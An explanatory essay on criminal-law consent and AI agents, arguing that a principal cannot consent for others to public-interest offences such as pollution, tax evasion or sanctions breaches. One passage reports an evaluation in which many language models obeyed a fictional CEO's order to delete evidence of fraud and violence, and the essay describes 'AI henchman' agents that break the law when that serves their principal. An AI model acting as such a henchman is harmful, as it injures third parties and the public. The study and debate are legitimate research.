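# Crimes against the public or the state: why a principal's consent does not excuse an AI agent's act

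## AI agents, principals and what consent does in criminal law

In criminal law, consent is a person's agreement to an act that affects their own interests. A surgeon who operates on a willing patient therefore commits no assault, and a friend who drives away in a borrowed car commits no theft. Consent is no defence to some other offences, including drug dealing, market manipulation, tax evasion, pollution and breaches of sanctions, even when everyone who takes part has agreed. Lawyers drew this distinction with human offenders in mind, but it now matters for AI agents too, because people give them tasks that can fall into either category and may say they agree to whatever those tasks involve.

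An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through computers, such as sending messages, moving money or changing files, as well as by producing text. Its principal is the person or body whose instructions it carries out.

### Loyal agents, law-following agents and henchmen

Much of the discussion starts from *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the Fordham Law Review by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues. They define an "AI agent" as a system that can perform any computer-based task as competently as a human expert. They acknowledged that no such system existed when they wrote, but pointed to early products such as OpenAI's Operator, released in preview in January 2025. In a later workshop report, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe that definition as only illustrative and expect policymakers to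 need a more formal and probably broader one. A broader definition is more useful for criminal law, because a system can place a trade or book a waste lorry without matching an expert at everything.

Lawyers and economists have long used the word "agent" for anyone who acts on another's behalf, and O'Keefe and colleagues apply it to a simplified case with one human principal and one AI agent. The agent is loyal if it consistently acts for the principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions. Loyal agents can still be designed to respond differently when the principal orders a crime, or when a crime would be the quickest way to carry out an innocent order. A law-following AI is an AI agent designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means when carrying out lawful ones. An "AI henchman" is equally loyal but treats a legal prohibition as a drawback to weigh, and it breaks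 the law when that serves its principal.

A competent AI henchman avoids crimes that would bring its principal more trouble than profit, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it with the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who looks at the law only to predict what will happen to him if he breaks it. A henchman therefore behaves like an agent designed to obey the law where detection is likely and penalties are heavy, but not where detection is unlikely or penalties are light. This is a problem for offences such as tax evasion or a willing drug sale, where often nobody has a reason to call the police.

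*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) provides some evidence of how current systems behave. Rivasseau gave 16 language models the job of monitoring staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm, told them to obey the chief executive and reminded them that their primary goal was profit. In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to see the chief executive and then writes from the basement, bleeding and asking for help. The chief executive tells the model that he has dealt with the employee permanently and orders it to delete the employee's messages. In total, the models obeyed in 105 of 160 runs, ten per model, and in 85 of those 105 they reasoned openly about the fraud or the violence before complying. Seven models obeyed every time and four never did. One of those four, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, tried to get help in all ten of its runs.

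This is a single scenario with a prompt that pushed hard toward obedience, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Rivasseau ran it in January 2026, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. It does show that henchman behaviour occurs in actual models and varies a great deal between developers. But it tests only the crude case of a plain order to hide a crime. A system that refuses to cover up an assault might still comply when a principal truthfully says that everyone involved has agreed.

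### The limit on obedience

A human agent's duty of loyalty already does not extend to breaking the law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and, in general, obedience.

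An agent's duty of obedience covers only lawful instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues, citing the Restatement and the legal encyclopaedia *American Jurisprudence*, explain that an agent has no duty to follow an instruction that may expose the agent to criminal, civil or administrative sanctions. Courts will not enforce a contract term in which an agent promises to do something unlawful, and an agent who breaks the law on orders remains personally liable.

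The same body of law also limits what a principal can delegate. An agent's authority comes from the principal and generally extends only to acts that the principal could lawfully perform. If the law forbids a factory owner to pour solvents into a river, the owner cannot authorize an employee or an AI agent to do it, and the owner's consent does not change that.

O'Keefe and colleagues use agency law as an analogy and do not argue that all of it should govern AI agents. Its definitions would fit AI agents badly because they require two "persons". *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, objects that work on AI agents relies heavily on this common-law relationship and leaves out civil law and other legal traditions. The objection is fair and is a good reason to consider consent under Swiss law as well as American law.

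### What "unlawful" means for an AI agent

A prosecutor can charge a human agent who obeys an illegal order, but not an AI agent. AI systems are not legal persons with independent rights and duties under current US law, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI systems consciousness, personhood or moral status. Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

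Strictly speaking, an AI agent cannot commit a crime. Here, an agent's act is "unlawful" if it would be unlawful for a human to do it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same test, under which an AI system follows the rules that would apply "as if such systems were human actors", whether or not those rules bind it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the practical reason that the behaviour of agents taking consequential actions will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever the agents' legal status.

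Some legislation already uses this construction. Kolt and colleagues cite California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which refer to conduct by AI models that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. All four crimes have an identifiable victim. Neither statute's wording mentions drug dealing, tax evasion or sanctions breaches, so the statutes are useful as examples of the method but less useful for offences that consent does not excuse.

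O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and impose actual duties on AI agents. They propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", their term for entities to which the law attributes actions and on which it imposes duties, even if they have no rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the other direction, since a small child has many rights and few duties. They argue that an entity able to read a law, reason about it and change its behaviour accordingly should have to do so. We do not blame a knife for a stabbing, they observe, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

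At a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, some participants feared that the proposal would draw attention away from the companies that develop AI systems. Others thought that giving AI agents duties without any rights would be unworkable, because deciding fairly whether an agent had broken a duty might require a right to counsel, a right of appeal and the means to raise a defence. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this second criticism in the workshop report, but still expect that AI agents could have far fewer rights than most legal persons.

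Another difficulty is that most crimes require intent, knowledge or a similar mental state, which an AI agent may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is arguably in large part a disposition to pursue an end, which a machine can have, and that courts mostly infer human intentions from outward signs. One can ask whether a human agent would have to refuse a given order without resolving that dispute. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws an AI agent should follow and how strictly.

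### Two ways in which consent defeats a charge

The Model Penal Code, a template for many American states' criminal codes, contains a general rule on consent. New Jersey's version has been in force since 1979. Under section 2C:2-10 of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Consent* (2024), the "consent of the victim" to the conduct or its result is a defence in two situations.

For some crimes, consent "negatives an element of the offense". An element is something the prosecution has to prove, and these crimes include lack of consent among their elements. Theft is the clearest example. If the owner lent the car, the borrower did not take it unlawfully by driving it away, so the charge fails.

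In the other situation, consent "precludes the infliction of the harm or evil sought to be prevented" by the law that defines the offence, though the conduct may look just like the crime. The commentary to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Consent; general*, a nearly identical provision, gives the example of a person who lets someone demonstrate a wrestling hold on them. The demonstrator grips the person and uses force, but does not inflict the evil that the law of assault exists to prevent.

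Both states qualify the rule. When the charge is based on bodily harm, New Jersey allows the defence only if the harm is not serious, the harm is a foreseeable hazard of a lawful joint activity such as a contact sport, or the consent establishes a separate justification under the code. Agreement does not count as consent if the person is legally incompetent to authorise the conduct, plainly cannot judge its harmfulness because of youth, mental illness or intoxication, or was induced to agree by force, duress or certain kinds of deception. According to the Hawaii commentary, the general principle should not extend to all types of harm.

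New Jersey's general rule on consent refers to the consent "of the victim". On the face of the text, a defendant cannot rely on the agreement of a customer, an accomplice or an employer unless that person is also the one the offence injures. An AI agent's principal is in the same position as the employer. Sometimes the principal is the only person with anything to lose, and then their consent may settle the matter. Where an offence injures no particular person, there is nobody whose consent would count under this rule.

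German and Swiss writers make a distinction roughly similar to the one between the two routes. Thommen, in *Consent*, a chapter on Swiss criminal law, explains that assent (*Einverständnis*) traditionally removes an element of the crime, while consent (*Einwilligung*) justifies an act that does fit the definition. A person who picks a neighbour's apple with permission has not "taken it away" in the sense theft requires. A surgeon does inflict bodily harm, on this view, but the patient's informed agreement justifies it. Thommen doubts that the label matters much, since valid agreement leads to an acquittal either way.

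### Four conditions of valid consent

The Swiss Criminal Code has no general provision on consent, so courts and scholars have worked out the requirements. Thommen lists four, and all of them must hold:

1. The person declares the consent.
2. The person is capable of giving it.
3. The person is entitled to give up the interest in question.
4. The person acts voluntarily.

A declaration of consent can be informal. A regular customer who sits down in the hairdresser's chair without a word has consented to the usual haircut. Scholars disagree on whether silent inward approval could be enough. Swiss law requires consent to exist when the act takes place. Later approval does not make up for missing consent, and the person may withdraw consent at any time before the act.

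In one of Thommen's examples, a gardener fells a large tree because she didn't check her email that morning and missed the owner's message cancelling the job. Swiss law judges her by what she believed to be true. She could have avoided the mistake, but negligence is not enough for criminal damage in Switzerland, so the court must acquit her. An AI agent halfway through a long task could miss a cancellation in the same way.

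Capacity means the ability to understand what an act will involve and to form a will of one's own about it. Swiss law sets no fixed age for capacity, and the decision need not be sensible. According to Thommen, a young man in love can validly consent to having his girlfriend's name tattooed on his forehead, provided he understands that the tattoo is permanent. Consent is not voluntary if it is obtained by coercion or deception. If police officers get into a home by pretending to have a search warrant, the occupant has not validly consented to their entry. Having to choose between two evils does not by itself make consent involuntary.

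A principal can easily agree clearly, understand the plan and be under no pressure. But entitlement, the third requirement, depends on whose interest is at stake, not on the principal's state of mind. Thommen gives the example of a farmer who may do as she likes with her own land but cannot validly consent to someone dumping toxic waste on it, because the interest in an unpolluted environment is not hers alone. An AI agent that checks only whether its principal is informed and sincere has not checked entitlement, which is at issue in drug, market, tax, pollution and sanctions offences.

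### Consent, instruction and licence

Criminal law distinguishes between consent, instructions and licences, which people confuse in everyday speech. To consent is to give up an interest of one's own, as when a man lets a friend read his private letters. To instruct is to tell someone to act, as when a shopkeeper tells an AI agent to order more paper bags. A licence is permission from a competent public authority to do something otherwise prohibited, such as an environmental agency's permit for a factory to discharge treated water into a river.

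A principal often gives an instruction and consent in the same sentence. When a photographer tells her AI agent to delete her own picture archive, she both orders the deletion and gives up her interest in keeping the archive. If she tells it to delete a competitor's archive, she may use the same words and tone, but she gives only an order, because the interest belongs to the competitor. Suppose she asks the agent to sell a specialised lens to a buyer abroad, and the law forbids the export without a licence. She and the buyer are both willing, but the permission has to come from the state, and her confirming the order cannot replace it.

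## Why a person can give up only an interest of their own

The photographer's agreement could not stand in for an export licence because what she agreed to give up was not hers. The same reasoning applies to a polluted river or a false tax return, and it needs two terms. A protected interest is what a criminal prohibition exists to safeguard, such as a person's body, fair market prices or clean water (German lawyers call it a *Rechtsgut*). Its holder is the person, public or state body to whom it belongs. The argument then runs:

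1. Consent excuses an act because the holder of the protected interest gives that interest up.
2. A person can give up only what is theirs.
3. Some offences protect an interest that the principal does not hold, or does not hold alone.
4. The principal's consent to such an offence therefore leaves the wrong intact.

The first two lines are claims about consent in general, and most of the theoretical dispute is about them. The third is a claim about particular offences, and a lawyer has to establish it separately for each one. The words "or does not hold alone" matter because a single act can affect both a private interest and a public interest, meaning one that the community or the state holds and that no individual can give up alone.

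### The farmer's land and other people's water

Thommen's farmer can let walkers cross her land, let a neighbour's sheep graze on it or let a friend churn it up with a quad bike. Suppose a contractor offers to pay her for permission to bury drums of solvent in a corner of the field. If she agrees, he does not trespass by driving in or wrong her by ruining her soil. But she cannot consent to polluting the water under the field, because other people drink it. If she tells an AI agent to book the lorry, her ownership of the land lets her permit the lorry to enter but not to unload the drums.

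Roman law already made a similar distinction. The maxim *volenti non fit iniuria* (a willing person suffers no wrong) developed from a passage by the jurist Ulpian that Thommen quotes, in which someone sells a son who has agreed to the sale. Ulpian denies the son a claim for injury because he consented, but allows the father to sue in his own name, so the son's consent gives up only the son's claim.

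Parents can consent to a child's operation, even though the body is not theirs, because under Swiss law they decide as the child's representatives. They must follow the child's best interests. Thommen points out that Jehovah's Witnesses may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for themselves but not for their child. A private principal does not represent the public even in this limited way. A competent authority may, so its licence can permit an act that an owner's agreement cannot.

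### Why consent excuses at all

Whether people can give up only their own interests depends on why consent excuses an act. Thommen compares three explanations, based on waiver, a balancing of interests, and autonomy.

On the waiver account, a person who consents renounces the protection of the law. This would fit the claim that people can give up only their own interests, since they can renounce only protection that is theirs. Thommen rejects the account because, under Article 7 of the Swiss Code of Criminal Procedure, prosecutors must pursue many offences, including theft, even if the victim would rather let the matter drop. A defender of the account could reply that this victim relents after the theft, and that renouncing protection beforehand is different. But if the protection were hers to renounce, it is hard to see why she could do so only before the theft.

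The balancing account treats the injury as a real harm that consent outweighs. Fehr describes the usual version in *Consent and the Constitution*, an article on Canadian law. An assault causes suffering even if the person agreed to it, so there is always some reason to prohibit it, but respect for the person's choice about their own body counterbalances the suffering. On this view, sex involves no wrong that needs outweighing, so lack of consent belongs in the definition of sexual assault. Thommen objects to the balancing account by asking why an act that the person agreed to should count as a wrong at all. The legal scholar Luis Chiesa, whom Fehr discusses, adds that consent does not fit the usual logic of justification, because hitting a willing partner does not avert an evil as self-defence does. Fehr replies that the law can also justify conduct that is merely permissible.

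Balancing supports the argument only loosely. If consent is one consideration to be weighed among others, the farmer's wish to use her land as she likes must be weighed against her neighbours' need for drinking water. Their need would usually outweigh her wish. But if there were only a few drums and the payment would save her farm, her interest might outweigh theirs, and she would have given up a little of her neighbours' water because she needed the money. Public authorities do weigh such interests when they decide on permits, but they are supposed to do it on everyone's behalf.

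Thommen prefers the explanation based on autonomy, on which the law protects a person's goods because people need them to live by their own decisions. Freely giving up one of those goods is also such a decision. Because the person gives up the good itself, there is no violation to excuse. This explanation supports the argument best. Autonomy literally means making one's own laws. The farmer makes a decision about her own life when she lets a friend churn up her field, but when she agrees to solvent in the groundwater she is also deciding for her neighbours. Respect for her autonomy is no reason to let her do that, and her neighbours' autonomy is a reason not to.

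In *Consent in Modern Criminal Law*, an article on New Zealand and on England and Wales, Sullivan and Simester distinguish consent from assent. Assent is the fact that a person said yes, nodded or shook hands. Consent is the legal conclusion that the person's choice changed somebody else's rights or duties. A patient's consent, for example, relieves the surgeon of a duty not to cut. An AI agent that reads "I agree to this" has found assent, but whether that amounts to consent depends, among other things, on whether the person who typed the words had any power over the duty in question.

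### The power to release someone from a duty

*A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights* (Sreenivasan, 2005) sets out the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of that power. In Hart's view, a person has a right against someone else when they control one of that other person's duties. Full control consists of three powers: to waive the duty, to choose whether to enforce it after a breach, and to waive any compensation owed for the breach. The farmer has all three over her neighbour's duty to keep off her land. She can invite him in. If he comes uninvited, she can choose whether to sue, and if he then owes her money, she can let him off paying.

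Hart described duties of this kind as "a species of normative property belonging to the right holder". If a duty is like property, only the right holder can give it up. The contractor owes the public a duty not to poison the groundwater, so the farmer cannot release him from it, just as she cannot cancel his debt to the bank.

Criminal law gives individuals much less control over duties than property or contract law does. A Swiss burglary victim, for example, cannot call off the prosecution. The philosopher Nigel Simmonds, who defends Hart's theory, accepts that criminal law gives nobody an individual right against murder or assault, because nobody can waive those prohibitions.

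When an owner lends her car, the law of theft still applies to the borrower if he takes the radio and sells it. Her consent matters only because theft requires a lack of consent. A pollution offence could in principle make a landowner's consent relevant in the same way, but it would then protect the landowner and not the people who drink the water.

Sreenivasan raises a serious objection to Hart's theory. Workers seem to have a right not to be employed in unsafe conditions, and everyone has a right not to be enslaved, yet people cannot waive either right. On Hart's view, a right that its holder cannot waive, enforce or otherwise control makes no sense. Sreenivasan thinks such rights do make sense, and that a right can be stronger when its holder cannot waive it, because nobody can then press the holder into giving it up. Philosophers still argue about this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of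 Philosophy cites work that questions whether unwaivable rights are logically possible.

If Sreenivasan is right, a person's inability to give up an interest does not prove that the interest belongs to someone else. For example, a miner's safety may be his own interest even though he cannot agree to work in an unsafe shaft. We therefore have to establish whose water it is by other means before we can use Hart's theory to explain why the farmer cannot release the contractor.

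### If every crime is a public wrong

Someone who borrows a car with the owner's consent does not steal it, but a critic could object that the argument implies otherwise. The state prosecutes crimes in the public's name, and English lawyers since William Blackstone in the 18th century have described crimes as public wrongs. If every crime wrongs the public, then every offence protects an interest that the victim does not hold alone, and the victim's consent should never excuse it.

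The objection confuses who prosecutes with whose interest the law protects. Duff (2014), in *Torts, crimes and vindication*, defends a version of the public-wrong view that avoids this confusion. Duff argues that citizens owe the victim of a mugging solidarity, so they treat the wrong done to her as their wrong too and join her in calling the mugger to account. In his view, the mugger answers in court for that shared wrong, not for some separate damage to public order. If she had given the man her purse as a present, he would have done her no wrong, and her fellow citizens would have no wrong to share.

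Duff writes that when an offence has no identifiable victim, "the polity as a whole is the only victim". His examples include breaches of rules that serve the public good, fraud on the public purse and threats to essential services. The people who carry out such an offence together may all agree to it, but their agreement is not the victim's consent because they are not the victim.

Lamond (2007), in *What is a Crime?*, argues that crimes are public wrongs because the community is responsible for punishing them, and that they deserve punishment because they show disrespect for an important value. He denies that a crime has to wrong the public. A racist attack may well feel like an attack on everyone in the victim's group, but thieves are rarely hostile to property owners as such, and the rest of the community does not normally take a theft as an attack on itself. Lamond also rejects the theory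 that crimes are public because they spread fear, since bribery and tax fraud seldom frighten anybody. On his view, driving away a borrowed car shows no disrespect for property, but burying solvent above a water supply shows disrespect for other people's health even if the landowner approves.

The four-step argument works with either theory, because neither makes the principal the sole holder of the interest in clean water or public revenue. Procedural law also separates who can decide on a prosecution from whose interest the offence protects. According to Duff, the prosecution of some offences in Germany, including trespass, depends on a request from the victim. A householder who never makes the request has still suffered a trespass. In England and Wales, as Lamond notes, private individuals can prosecute, although the state may take over the case and stop it. Bringing a prosecution does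 not give a private individual ownership of the interest that the offence protects.

Duff's account fits less well when victims want no prosecution, since he accepts that the state makes the wrong done to a victim its own even against her wishes. *Public Wrongs and the ‘Criminal Law’s Business’* (Dempsey 2011) sketches an alternative meant to explain such cases better. But a victim can refuse the state's help without having consented to the crime, as when a man won't testify against a brother who hit him.

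### A valley in which everyone agrees

If clean water belongs to everybody, the principal has a share in it too, but he cannot give up that share without giving up everyone else's. If he agrees to the dumping of solvents in a river, he cannot confine them to his own portion of the water. A part-owner of a racehorse, by contrast, can sell his share and leave the other owners with theirs.

The case is harder when everybody agrees. A tannery might offer each household in a valley money for permission to discharge waste into the valley's only river, and all 400 residents might sign. Four friends who own a piano together can chop it up if they all agree, so it is fair to ask why the river should be different.

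In a real valley the signatures would not be enough. The river flows on to people who never signed. Some of the 400 are too young to consent, and other people will be born there or move in next year. If a resident withdraws her consent in spring, last winter's chromium will still be in the riverbed. On Duff's account, the victim is also the whole political community, and the valley is only part of it.

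Suppose instead that the river is a lake with no outlet, all 400 residents are competent adults, nobody will ever join them, and the waste will break down before it can affect anyone else. If the law protects only people's use of the water, everyone with that interest has given it up, and the four-step argument no longer identifies a wrong. But if the law also protects fish, or the lake for its own sake, the residents' signatures do not cover everything the law protects.

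The discharge would remain illegal in either case until someone with authority permitted it, because the law does not change when 400 people sign a tannery's contract. Those with authority also have less freedom to decide as they please than the owners of a piano do. Lamond points out that the victim of a civil wrong may sue or not as she pleases, whereas the community's decisions about prosecution have to reflect the public interest. It seems reasonable to expect the same of an authority deciding about a lake.

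Unanimous consent could therefore defeat the argument in principle, but this hardly matters for AI agents, which take instructions from a particular person or body. A private principal cannot speak for everyone who holds an interest in a river, even if he knows that the neighbours approve.

### Limits on injuring one's own body

Consent can also fail when the interest belongs entirely to the person who consents. New Jersey's rule against consent to serious bodily harm is one example, and the best-known English authority is the House of Lords' *R v Brown* (1993). A group of men had injured one another in consensual sadomasochistic encounters. After the trial judge ruled that the injured men's consent was no defence, the defendants pleaded guilty to assaults causing actual bodily harm, and three also pleaded guilty to wounding. A majority of the House of Lords upheld the convictions.

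Lord Templeman, in the majority, explained that under English law consent prevents a conviction for common assault, in which nobody suffers actual bodily harm. If there is actual bodily harm, consent is a defence only if the injury was a foreseeable part of a lawful activity such as surgery, tattooing, ear-piercing or boxing. He declined to add sadomasochism to the list. He rejected counsel's argument that people may do as they please with their own bodies, calling it a slogan that was not enough to decide a question of policy, and pointed out that the law also forbids people to harm themselves with drugs.

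He gave several kinds of reason. He thought the practices were dangerous and degrading to those who took part, which is a reason to protect people from their own choices. He also doubted whether all the injured men had really consented, given their youth and the use of drink and drugs. That doubt was a reason to examine each man's consent, but not to rule out consent altogether. His comparison with drugs appealed to a public interest in preventing harm to society.

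The older law of maiming rested on the king's interest. Lord Templeman recounts that a man could not validly consent to losing a limb he needed for fighting, because the king would lose a soldier. That rule fits the four-step argument exactly, since the limb was in a sense partly the king's. Modern English law has dropped the military reason but still restricts consent to serious injury.

Under section 228 of the German Criminal Code, a person who injures someone with their consent acts unlawfully only if the act is "contrary to morality despite the consent" (Thommen's translation). The Swiss code has no such provision, but most Swiss writers hold that consent to serious injury is valid only if the injury seems reasonable given the person's objective interests. Under this test, a person can validly consent to donating a kidney but not to female genital mutilation.

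Thommen thinks Swiss lawyers copied the German restriction uncritically. He notes that donating a kidney counts as reasonable only if the donor is not paid, and he asks how a court should classify a full-face tattoo, with the outer ear removed, that fulfils someone's lifelong dream. Fehr instead concludes from such limits that autonomy alone cannot explain how consent works. The four-step argument does not depend on who is right, because it requires only that people cannot give up interests that are not their own, and there may be further limits on which of their own interests they can give up.

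Countries differ on how far the restriction should go. Sullivan and Simester compare an English case from 2018 with a New Zealand case from 2009. The English court held a tattooist guilty of wounding despite his customer's consent, because the procedure was very dangerous and could have caused a life-threatening infection. The New Zealand appeal court quashed the convictions of someone who had cut decorative scars into the skin of two girls aged 15 and 16, and called for a high level of respect for the autonomy of people who choose such activities.

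An AI agent therefore needs different information in the two situations. If its principal wants to book an extreme body modification, the agent needs to know how serious the injury would be, what it is for, whether the principal understands it and which country's law applies. If the farmer wants a lorry-load of solvent buried, the agent can know all of this and still not know whether anyone may lawfully bury it.

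## What makes a protected interest public

The farmer cannot consent to solvent under her field because the groundwater is a public interest. Consent from the right person can still excuse an act against state property or against many private interests added together, though both are easily mistaken for public interests.

### Ten thousand victims and a government laptop

Suppose a website sells 10,000 fake concert tickets at €20 each, taking €200,000 in total. The law of fraud protects each buyer's own money, even if newspapers call the sale a national scandal and the public prosecutor brings charges. If the seller had told 3,000 of the buyers that the tickets were fake, and they had bought them anyway as souvenirs, he would have defrauded only the other 7,000, who paid €140,000 in total. Each buyer's agreement covers only that buyer's €20. Together, the buyers' interests in their money form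 an aggregated interest, which is a sum of private interests that each have their own holder.

A government laptop belongs to the state much as a bakery's van belongs to the bakery. The ministry can lock it in a cupboard, and only one official can type on it at a time. Hefendehl's (2023) lecture notes on consent in German criminal law, *Einwilligung und mutmaßliche Einwilligung*, explain that consent must come from the holder of the interest or from someone else with power to dispose of it, such as the holder's representative. An equipment manager whose job includes disposing of old machines can therefore give the laptop to a school without the school committing theft, but a clerk without that power cannot give it to anyone. If either tells an AI agent to arrange the delivery, the agent needs to check whether that person's job allows them to give the laptop away.

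Now suppose the manager has the power to give laptops away but takes €100 from the school's headmaster for choosing his school. Her authority over the laptops does not extend to the public's trust that officials do not sell their decisions, which is Hefendehl's example of an interest that no individual can dispose of.

### Three marks of a collective interest

German writers have tried to say more exactly what sets such interests apart. Hefendehl (2002), in *¿Debe ocuparse el derecho penal de riesgos futuros?*, begins with the number of people served: an individual interest serves one person or a particular group, and a collective interest serves people in general. He then sharpens this with three marks, which he takes from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

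1. Nobody can exclude anyone else from the good (non-excludability).
2. One person's use of it does not reduce another's (non-rivalry).
3. It is impossible, in concept, in fact and in law, to divide the good into parts and assign them to individuals (non-distributivity).

Hefendehl's main example is the security of a state. Protecting one resident from invasion leaves no less protection for her neighbours. She cannot exclude them from it, and she has no share of it to sell.

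The third mark bears most directly on consent. A ticket buyer can write off her own €20 because the total loss divides into 10,000 separate losses. If a good has no individual shares, no one has a part of it to give up. The first two marks explain why a person's attempt to do so would affect other people.

The philosopher Joseph Raz reached a similar idea from political theory. He defined a common good as something that serves people's interest "in a conflict-free, non-exclusive, and non-excludable way", not as the sum of what is good for individuals (quoted in Slater 2017, *Public Goods and Criminalisation*). He used the term "framing goods" for goods that must exist before a society can offer an adequate range of others. Slater's examples include the public peace, the public purse and a clean environment.

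Slater also borrows Raz's explanation of why people cannot sell their votes. Every adult citizen has a vote, and one who doesn't care about politics might gladly sell it. But if people routinely sold their votes, governments would stop responding to what citizens want, and everyone would be worse off, including children too young to vote. So a good can be divided among individuals and still be public in the respect that matters for consent.

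However, Slater's version of the idea is too broad to serve as a test of consent. He counts sexual integrity as a public good because everyone benefits from living in a society where people can generally choose freely in sexual matters. Yet the offence of rape guards that good by protecting individuals, and whether an act is rape depends on whether the particular person consented.

### Clean air, money, courts and taxes

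The three marks fit some familiar public interests much better than others.

| Interest | Open to everyone? | Undiminished by use? | Indivisible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | Yes | Yes for breathing, no for exhaust | Yes |
| A trustworthy currency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable courts | Mostly, though fees deter some people | Yes for honest judgments, no for hearing time | Yes |
| Tax revenue | No, the state chooses who receives payments | No | No, parliament divides it in each budget |

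Currency is the best example of a public interest. A shopper owns the banknote in her wallet but not the general trust that leads shops to accept it. If she knowingly buys forged notes at half price, she and the forger both consent to the sale, but they cannot consent for everyone else who relies on that trust.

Air and water are harder to classify. Economists commonly treat such shared resources as open to all but rival. *Gemeingüter sind nicht, sie werden gemacht* illustrates rivalry with an apple that several people cannot bite into at once. Breathing leaves practically as much air as before, but a chimney uses up some of the air's capacity to carry away smoke, and another factory cannot use that same capacity.

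Hefendehl's own classification, in *Die Rechtsgutslehre und der Besondere Teil des Strafrechts* (2012), sorts genuine collective interests into four groups: trust, as in the safety of money; the functions of the state; social resources that people can use up, such as the environment; and state funds that people can use up, as when employers withhold social insurance contributions. The last two groups therefore fit the non-rivalry mark badly. One could keep the mark by applying it only to ordinary enjoyment, such as breathing or swimming, but pollution offences concern using the resource up.

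Perjury laws protect trust in the courts, which is a different good from hearing time. Hearing time is scarce because a judge who spends a day on one dispute cannot spend it on another. Suppose a couple live in a country that requires a year's separation before divorce, and they agree to swear falsely that they parted 12 months ago. Both want the divorce and neither loses any money. Although they can agree to end their marriage, neither can release the other from the duty to tell the court the truth. Hörnle (2019), in *One Masterprinciple of Criminalization*, treats perjury and corruption as offences against shared institutions, which the law punishes to prevent a loss of trust in courts and public offices.

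Tax revenue has none of the three marks if it is treated simply as money. A euro spent on a bridge cannot also pay a nurse, and the state can exclude people from a benefit scheme. Tax revenue is therefore more like the government laptop than clean air. Slater avoids the problem by treating the public purse as a framing good, valuable because it pays for the institutions that everyone relies on. That is reasonable, but the answer on consent would be the same if tax revenue were simply state property, because neither the taxpayer nor the customer who agrees to pay him in cash is an official with power to write off the tax debt.

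The marks are therefore useful evidence that an interest is public, but an interest can lack one or more of them and still be beyond a private person's control. The category is also large. By Hefendehl's count, 37% of the offences in the German Criminal Code protect collective interests and 56% protect individual ones. In Chile's code the collective share is 47%. He admits that some of the sorting is a matter of interpretation. The German count also covers only the main code, so it omits drug dealing and tax evasion, which are in separate statutes.

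### A thousand firms on one river

A single act rarely does visible damage to a public interest. Hefendehl thinks it is hard to imagine one crime shaking confidence in a currency, and suggests a perfectly executed scheme that puts thousands of forged notes into circulation. His more realistic example is a coastal factory that discharges its waste on a particular day. The sea absorbs the waste without serious harm, but the harm becomes serious if most of the factories along the coast do the same.

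According to Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters* (1995), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined "accumulative harm" as harm to a person that many people's actions cause together, although no single action would have been enough. Kernohan gives the example of car exhaust, since no car emits enough to hurt anyone but a city full of them can make the air unhealthy.

Suppose a river can absorb 600 units of waste a day, and 1,000 firms each discharge one unit. The river receives 400 units more than it can absorb, and people in the town downstream fall ill. Any of the firms can truthfully make two claims:

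- If it alone had discharged waste, the river would have absorbed its one unit and nobody would have fallen ill.
- If it alone had stopped, the river would still have received 999 units, which is 399 too many.

Its discharge was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary to overload the river. *What's the Harm in Climate Change?* (Godoy, 2017) describes the same excuse in debates about whether individuals have duties to cut their own emissions. All 1,000 firms on the river can truthfully give this excuse, but the people in the town are still ill.

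A unit of discharge that would be harmless by itself can still do harm in the river as it was, because its effect depends on what else is in the water. Once the other firms have used up the river's capacity, one more unit stays in the water. If one firm stops, the excess falls from 400 units to 399, so if illness rises steadily with the excess, that firm's discharge makes some people's illness slightly worse or slightly more likely. Dividing the excess equally would attribute 0.4 units to each firm.

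The excuse is stronger if the damage comes all at once. If the fish survive any load up to 600 units and all die at 601, a firm that stops while the other 999 carry on saves none of them. But a firm rarely knows how many others will discharge that day. If every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that exactly 600 will, in which case this firm's unit kills all the fish. A small chance of causing the whole loss is a reason for restraint, just as a small certain contribution is. A firm that knew its unit would make no difference could still escape this argument.

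A legislature can set a limit for the river rather than leave the question to each firm's estimate. It might, for instance, allow each of the 1,000 firms to discharge 0.6 units and make it a crime to exceed that allowance. The prosecutor then does not need to trace anyone's illness to a particular pipe.

The victims can be as hard to identify as the culprits. Suppose the town normally has 50 cases of stomach illness a year and now has 80. The river has made 30 people ill, but doctors cannot tell which of the 80 patients they are, so no patient can prove that the river caused her illness, and perhaps none complains to the police. Other offences may slightly raise everyone's risk or slightly worsen a service that everyone uses, so even perfect medical or financial records would not identify individual victims.

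Harm of this kind is also hard to describe as a violation of a right that one person holds against another. Kernohan argues that the language of rights works well enough for pollution from a single source, but that neither Hart's theory of rights nor its main rivals can justify protecting people from pollution that is both public and accumulative. On Hart's theory, a sick resident would have to say which of 1,000 firms owed her a duty not to discharge pollutants, and what she would be waiving if she released one of them from that duty.

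### The debate about victimless crimes

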